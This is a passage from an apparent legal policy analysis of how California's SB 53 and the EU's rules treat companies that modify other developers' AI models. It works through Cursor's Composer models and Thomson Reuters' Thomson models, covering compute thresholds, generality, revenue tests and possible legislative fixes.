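The Commission's underlying question is whether the model changed significantly, and Cursor's tests suggest that it did. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7. (Kimi's developer reported a slightly higher starting score of 50.8.) Cursor also found that reinforcement learning improved both the average result and the best of several attempts. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best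 of several attempts barely changed except in the smallest models. Cursor's evidence is only suggestive because the company evaluated its own model, but it comes from a model of commercial size.

### Is a coding model "designed for generality of output"?

Compute matters under SB 53 only if the model is a foundation model. The statute requires a foundation model to be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Composer might not meet the generality requirement.

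The best argument for excluding Composer is Cursor's description of it. Cursor's technical report calls Composer 2 "a specialized model designed for agentic software engineering" and attributes its low running cost to specializing entirely in coding. At launch, customers could use Composer 2.5 only inside Cursor's products, according to Digital Applied. The word "designed" also points to the developer's intent, which was to make a coding model.

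Paragraph (i)(1) requires the modified model to be a foundation model, and (i)(2) requires the preceding model to be one too. Kimi K2.5's generality doesn't settle whether the modified model qualifies, because a modifier could in principle turn a general model into a narrower one.

Composer probably did not become narrow enough for that. It still takes in and produces ordinary text, and Cursor's stated uses include answering questions, writing plans and monitoring long-running jobs. Software is also an unusually broad field, since the same model might write both a payroll system and a physics simulation. Nothing in the published training method was meant to remove what Kimi K2.5 knew about other subjects.

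A court would also have to consider that, if coding models were excluded, a company could use 2 × 10^26 operations to turn a general model into an expert coding model and have no obligations under SB 53, regardless of whose compute counts. Yet cyberattacks are among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, and programming skill is useful for carrying them out. Because courts must construe the act liberally, Composer would more likely than not count as a foundation model. The argument would be much weaker for a model that could only complete lines of code.

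The European definition makes it harder for Cursor to argue that Composer 2 is too specialized to count. It covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market. A developer's narrow aim therefore matters less than the model's abilities. The technical report evaluates Composer 2 only on software work, so a regulator would need to test whether it still performs well on other tasks.

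### The successor and SpaceX's revenue

Cursor announced with Composer 2.5 that it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and a plan to release within weeks. In June, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* that the model had more than 1.5 trillion parameters and that pre-training used over 100,000 chips.

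Ten times Composer 2.5's estimated total is 4 × 10^26 operations, four times California's threshold. If Cursor meant ten times Composer 2's total, the figure is 2.4 × 10^26. A hundred thousand chips as fast as B200s could perform 4 × 10^26 operations in about seven weeks at 40 percent utilisation, so the reported hardware is consistent with that total. The new model is also meant to work beyond coding, which removes most of the doubt about its generality.

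Cursor has no earlier developer here whose compute it might inherit. But two developers are working together, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to divide a joint run between them. If each company used half of 4 × 10^26 operations, each passed 10^26 by itself. If Cursor used less than a quarter, it would not be a frontier developer on the own-compute or split reading.

A company that directs a training run on rented chips has used that compute in the ordinary sense. If only the owner of the chips counted as using them, every developer that relies on a cloud provider would escape the law. On this view, Cursor could count as having used much of the compute even if SpaceX owned every chip.

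If Cursor intended to use more than 10^26 operations itself, it became a frontier developer when it began training, but its transparency report isn't due until it releases the model. SB 53 requires developers to publish these reports on their own websites and doesn't create a central register, so outsiders have to check each company's site.

Cursor would also be a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Indian Express reported in May that Cursor's annualised revenue exceeded $2 billion. That figure projects a recent period over a full year, so a company growing this fast could have taken in much less during 2025.

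SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor makes that uncertainty less important. SB 53 treats a company that controls another as its affiliate, and SpaceX's annual revenue is far above $500 million. It is still unclear when that revenue starts to count, because the statute doesn't specify whether an affiliate's revenue counts for a year before the two companies were connected. SpaceX announced its plan in April 2026, and by June The Decoder described Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, as already acquired. From January 2027 the relevant year will be 2026, when the companies were connected for at least part of the time.

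The purchase changes nothing for Composer 2.5, because revenue alone cannot make a company a frontier developer. The affiliate rule also would not add SpaceX's compute to Cursor's if Cursor fine-tuned one of SpaceXAI's Grok models.

### The Thomson models

Thomson Reuters disclosed much more about its own training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for legal, tax and journalistic work, published in August. The larger, Thomson-1.0-Large, starts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model with 17 billion active parameters. The smaller starts from Qwen3.6-35B. The company retrained all the parameters and calls the results general-purpose frontier models, so there is little question about whether they are general-purpose.

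The team calculated compute using the hardware method in the Commission's guidelines. It separately counted the chips that ran "judge" models during reinforcement learning.

| Stage of Thomson-1.0-Large | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.50 × 10^23 | 54% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning, excluding judges | 1.78 × 10^23 | 39% |
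| Judges | 2.6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Total | 4.60 × 10^23 | 100% |

The smaller model took 1.63 × 10^23 operations, 10 percent of them for the judges. A developer might leave out work like this under a narrow definition of training compute, although neither model is near a threshold where the omission would matter.

The totals look high because Chen and colleagues used 85 percent utilisation for continued pre-training, well above the 20 to 60 percent that Erben and colleagues consider typical. Chen and colleagues also took the larger model's utilisation figures from measurements on the smaller one, and applied the reinforcement learning figures to the judge chips too. The larger model's total falls to about 2.1 × 10^23 at a uniform 30 percent utilisation, and would be 7.1 × 10^23 at the chips' full rated speed.

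Comparing the fine-tuning compute with the original model's is harder, because Chen and colleagues don't give Qwen3.5's training compute. Thomson-1.0-Large has 17 billion active parameters, so its fine-tuning compute exceeds one third of the original only if Alibaba trained the base on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot used roughly 30 trillion for Kimi K2 and K2.5 together. If Alibaba used that many, the base took about 3.1 × 10^24 operations, and Thomson Reuters added 15 percent. In that case, Thomson Reuters is probably not a provider under the numerical test.

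The smaller model could be closer to the threshold. If its base has 3 billion active parameters and Alibaba also trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the modification used about 30 percent as much compute as the base model's training. Thomson Reuters might therefore become the provider of its smaller model before its larger one, even though modifying the smaller one took about a third as much compute as modifying the larger.

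If Thomson Reuters can't know or estimate Alibaba's figure, the Commission's fixed amount applies instead. For an original model without systemic risk, that amount is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. Thomson Reuters used fourteen times as many to train Thomson-1.0-Large, so it would count as a provider. A rough estimate like the one above might be enough to avoid the fixed amount.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither model reaches the European systemic-risk tier, because the compute used to modify each one is well below 10^25. The Commission's annex, however, also counts the compute used to produce the starting weights. Their conclusion is probably still right, because the larger model's base would have needed more than 90 trillion training tokens to take the total past 10^25. But their calculation shows how easily a modifier can count only its own compute, even when following the guidelines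 closely.

The Thomson project also included a small modification with large effects. Before the main training, the team made an intermediate model called Snowdon-1.0-Large, partly by training Qwen3.5 to follow a written set of values. This took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute used in the main training and far below one third of the compute used to train Qwen3.5. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3 percent, while the score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Most of that loss was recovered in the final model, Thomson-1.0-Large, which scored 93.4.

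### What two disclosed cases can show

The table uses the estimates above and assumes 30 trillion tokens for Thomson's base.

| Model | Original compute | Added compute | Added as a share of original | Above 10^26 in total? | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 300% | No | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 570% | No | Yes |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15% | No | Probably not |

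Composer shows that a modifier can use several times as much compute as the original developer. The Commission expected such modifications to become more common, and at least one company had made them within a year of the guidelines. Thomson shows that a modifier can improve a model noticeably for much less. Chen and colleagues report that the final run for the larger model cost under $450,000 and that the model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5 percent.

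Neither case shows what modifiers usually do. Cursor confirmed its base model only after users had identified it, and Thomson Reuters published its figures partly to persuade other institutions to follow its method. Companies without such reasons mostly disclose nothing. Some may be modifying much larger models, and outsiders often can't tell that a product contains someone else's model.

The two cases do help to locate the Californian dispute. Let s be the modifier's share of a model's total compute, T. The readings disagree about whether the modifier becomes a frontier developer only when

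10^26 < T ≤ 10^26 / s

At Cursor's 85 percent share, that range ends at about 1.18 × 10^26. A company that modifies models this heavily would soon exceed it and be covered under every reading. At Thomson Reuters' share of about 13 percent, the range extends to 7.7 × 10^26, and for a light fine-tune it has practically no upper limit. The choice of reading therefore matters most for companies that add little to a very large model.

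## What each reading would do in practice, and who can settle it

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, considered what the law would mean for companies that build on other companies' models. He thought the statute probably counts a base model's original compute when someone else fine-tunes it, but he worried about the consequences whether or not it does.

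### Airbnb and Cursor

Curl uses Airbnb, the home-rental company, as an example of how the law could reach too far. Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. If it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might become a frontier developer under the whole-history reading, although its core business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, it would immediately be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

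Whether this could happen depends on how much compute Alibaba used. The Qwen model behind Thomson-1.0-Large probably took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly one thirtieth of California's threshold. Airbnb could fine-tune that model without becoming a frontier developer under any of the readings.

Larger open-weight models would make the example realistic. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If even a few of their developers publish the models' parameters, many ordinary companies could be in the position Curl describes.

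Conversely, he worries that if the base model's compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could offer products at or near the frontier with little oversight. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is not yet an example, because its total compute is probably less than half the threshold, even including Moonshot's.

How much information the public then loses depends on whether the original developer had to report. In case 1, A should already have reported on its own model, so only B's changes go unreported, although the insecure-code experiments show that changes that take little compute can be serious. The public loses more in case 2, because neither company has to report anything under the own-compute and split readings.

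Curl points out that modifiers and regulators often can't learn how much compute went into the original model. This is mainly a problem for the whole-history reading, which makes B's duties depend on A's records. To win a penalty from B, the state would have to prove that the total exceeded 10^26, possibly with evidence from a company in another country. Under the other two readings, B can tell from its own records whether it has become a frontier developer. Under the split reading, B needs A's figure only if B is already a frontier developer, and a company with that much experience of large training runs is better placed than Airbnb to estimate it.

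### Which results fit the law's purposes

Official descriptions of SB 53 emphasize large AI companies and expensive training. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis of the bill for the Assembly's floor vote, refers to developers of the "most advanced, costly" AI systems. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, describes a requirement for "the largest AI companies". Airbnb is a large company but not a large AI company, and it did not pay for the costly part of Qwen's training.

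A supporter of the whole-history reading could reply that SB 53 is meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy by relying on companies to disclose what they know. Requiring more companies to report would produce more evidence, and the basic report is short.

This is a fair argument for requiring B to report on its own changes, but a weaker one for giving B all the duties of a frontier developer. Airbnb would know what data it used for fine-tuning, but not how Alibaba trained the base model or what Alibaba found in its safety tests. If a hundred companies fine-tuned the same model, the state might receive a hundred reports that mostly repeated each other.

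The revenue test makes the whole-history reading less harsh for small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a company meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. Under the whole-history reading, a company that fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 automatically meets the compute threshold, so revenue alone decides whether the heavier duties apply. A start-up that became a frontier developer this way would owe only the basic duties, while a large company outside the AI business would owe the heavier ones too.

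That result fits poorly with the advice behind the bill. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and a California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group cautioned against thresholds based on developer properties such as headcount and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. However, the group's stated concern was that developer thresholds might miss important companies, not that they might cover too many.

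California courts also try to avoid readings with absurd results. But in *In re D.B.* (2014), the state's Supreme Court said they can depart from clear wording for this reason only when the results would be so unreasonable that the Legislature could not have intended them. Requiring the paperwork from Airbnb probably isn't that unreasonable, because the Legislature deliberately counted revenue from every source and a company of Airbnb's size can afford to write a framework.

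But because the definitions in SB 53 are ambiguous, a court could compare the consequences of each reading without first finding any of them absurd. That comparison counts against the whole-history reading, which covers Airbnb and, unless a court adds a requirement that fine-tuning be material, hobbyists too.

Under the other readings, nobody is responsible for a frontier model in case 2, which is an odd result. But courts are usually more willing to accept a gap in a law than to impose duties the Legislature may not have intended, since legislators can fill the gap later. In SB 53's findings, the Legislature expressly anticipates further legislation on smaller companies. The law's purpose therefore favors the own-compute and split readings in case 1 and, less strongly, the whole-history reading in case 2.

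### Who can bring the question to court

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, so the first penalty case about a modified model would have to involve a company with revenue above $500 million. The defendant might well be a company like Airbnb, against which the whole-history reading is least attractive. The Attorney General would have a more sympathetic case against a large AI company that had added, say, 5 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model.

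A company could instead ask a court to declare that it is not a frontier developer. Few would want to draw attention to themselves by suing while the state is taking no action against them.

The Attorney General is willing to sue AI developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported in November 2026 that Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. OpenAI trains its own models, so that lawsuit is unlikely to clarify how the law treats those who modify someone else's model.

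A modifier could not safely assume that a court would resolve doubts in its favor. California courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favor of the defendant, but in *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the state's Supreme Court observed that they have generally not applied this rule to laws with only civil penalties. The court adopted the broader reading of the law in that case. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally also favors a broader reading. But due process requires fair notice of what a law prohibits, so a modifier that had tried and failed to learn how much compute the original developer used could reasonably argue against a large penalty.

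### The Department of Technology's review

Only California's legislators can change the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology's page on the law reproduces the department's instructions, which are to recommend changes to the definitions and send a report to the Legislature. Curl urged the department to adopt his solution and wrote that it "can update this definition", but it doesn't have that power.

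In preparing each annual report, the first of which is due by 1 January 2027, the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a person can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will apply
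- how complex it is to work out whether the law applies
- whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer

The third and fourth factors favor basing a developer's status on its own compute. A company planning to fine-tune a model knows roughly how many chips it will use, but under the whole-history reading it may never find out whether it is a frontier developer. The fifth factor doesn't clearly favor any reading, because SB 53 doesn't require either the original developer or the modifier to publish its compute. These factors apply to recommendations about what the definitions should become and don't govern how a court reads the present wording.

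The department accepted comments until June 2026 through an online form with separate sections for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It said it might publish the responses with the senders' names. In August, California's register of agency reports listed the January deadline but no completed report. The department does not appear to have published one by December.

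### How much an official interpretation would count

If the report includes the department's own view of whose compute counts, California courts would consider that view but could disagree with it. In *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the state's Supreme Court said that courts review regulations narrowly when the Legislature delegated the power to make them, but decide for themselves how much weight to give an agency's explanation of what a statute means. They give the explanation more weight if the agency has relevant expertise, considered the issue carefully and has been consistent.

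The department's view would deserve some weight on technical matters, such as whether generating attempts is part of reinforcement learning. It would deserve less on whether B "has used" compute that A paid for, which is a question of ordinary legal interpretation. The department also doesn't enforce the law.

The Attorney General can't adjust the definition by regulation but can issue a formal opinion if a legislator asks for one. California courts usually give such opinions considerable weight, though they don't have to follow them. An opinion would be the quickest way to get official guidance to modifiers, and it wouldn't require anyone to break the law first.

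### What the Legislature might do in 2027

The Legislature could answer the question by adding a sentence to the law. It has a good opportunity because Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would require new legislation. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the California Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, prepared the recommendations in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

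The recommendations would make the present uncertainty matter more. Random Lengths News describes state-set standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters also reports a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days now, and a requirement that developers of large AI systems show they can shut their models down in an emergency. Paying for independent testing at every stage is a much heavier burden than publishing a short report about a modified model, and a company that modifies a model can't arrange tests of training that another company finished a year earlier.

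Neither news report mentions a change to how SB 53 counts compute. CalMatters describes a proposal to make developers disclose the computing resources they use to automate AI development, but that figure would not show how much compute went into a particular model.

An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America. Without a faster procedure, modifiers will probably have to follow the current wording throughout 2027, unless a court interprets it first.

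### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York could clarify its version sooner. The amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make regulations to carry out the act. The office might be able to explain how a company should count compute when it starts from someone else's model. It could not rewrite the definition, and New York courts give agencies little deference on pure questions of statutory meaning. A New York regulation wouldn't bind California, but both states' laws use the same sentence for counting compute, so a California court might find New York's reasoning useful.

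Illinois will have independent auditors from 2028, but only for large frontier developers. A company that believes its fine-tuning doesn't count is unlikely to hire an auditor to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three states' laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is also a reason to let an agency adjust the counting rule without a new statute each time, as may be possible in New York.

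Congress could make the state definitions irrelevant by pre-empting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the act would not apply in that case. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The federal bills on testing and audits had not passed by November 2026, and any still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

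A federal definition would affect California even if it didn't displace SB 53, because the Department of Technology would generally have to recommend that California match it. Matching it would help only if it were clearer than SB 53's definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported Wiener's view that SB 53 would make a good national standard. If Congress copied SB 53's definitions word for word, the federal law would leave the same doubt about how they apply to those who modify models.

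### Comparing the possible fixes

Curl proposes counting all the compute used on a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Legislators could instead write the own-compute rule into the statute, adopt a fraction like the European Commission's, or set a fixed amount for modifiers, as SB 1047 did. They could also regulate companies instead of models, for example based on how much each spends on AI.

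In the table, the fraction and fixed-amount tests apply only if the model's total compute also exceeds 10^26.

| Fix | Clarity | Verifiability | Coverage of modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curl's limit to companies with a substantial AI business | Low, because "substantial" is hard to define | Outsiders can see what business a company is in, but may not know the total compute | Leaves out Airbnb; includes AI companies in cases 1 and 2, however little they add |
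| Own compute above 10^26 | High | Easy for the modifier; hard for outsiders | Includes case 3 only |
| More than a third of the original compute | High if the original figure is public | Poor if the original figure is secret | Includes cases 2 and 3; can miss large additions to very large models |
| At least 3 × 10^25 of added compute | High for the added amount; lower for the total | Easy for the modifier to check its own share; the total may be uncertain | Includes cases 2 and 3; misses cheap changes |
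| Company's total spending on AI | Fairly high, if the law defines the spending that counts | Fairly good, because auditors can check accounts | Includes big spenders whatever model they start from; misses small companies |

Curl admits that his approach is also ambiguous. Most large companies now build some AI, and a bank with a thousand machine-learning engineers might have a substantial AI business while being far from the frontier. His rule would also cover a company like Cursor if it made only a trivial change to a very large model. Its main advantage is that it addresses both of his worries by leaving out Airbnb without exempting every company that builds on open models.

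The own-compute rule would be the simplest to write and follow, but it would leave nobody responsible for the model in case 2. A fractional threshold would cover that case but have the same drawbacks as the European rule.

Regulating companies rather than models would avoid most questions about who trained what. The first version of New York's RAISE Act did this partly through a $100 million spending test, which narrowed the range of developers covered, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Financial accounts are easier to audit than counts of computing operations, but spending is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. A small company might fine-tune a frontier model in a dangerous way for a few thousand dollars.

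A fixed compute threshold for modifiers does best overall on the factors that the Department of Technology must consider. A company can plan around it, and it covers heavy modifiers without covering Airbnb. The number would be somewhat arbitrary. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have missed DeepSeek's R1-Zero even if its base model had been far above California's threshold, because the reinforcement learning used so little compute.

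Under the fixed amount, the modifier would also still need to know the total. Legislators could reduce that problem by requiring each frontier developer to state in its transparency report whether the model took more than 10^26 operations. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The requirement wouldn't help with models just below the threshold, whose developers may not have to publish a report, or with models from foreign developers that ignore California law. For those models, the state could provide a fallback amount, as the Commission does.

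Legislators can use different tests for different duties. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on the group's draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the draft for recognizing that different AI policies should use different criteria to decide whom they cover. SB 53 could require a short public report from any company that substantially changes a frontier model, and require a safety framework only from companies that have done a large share of the training. Airbnb would then have to publish a report about its customer-service model only if its fine-tuning had changed that model substantially.
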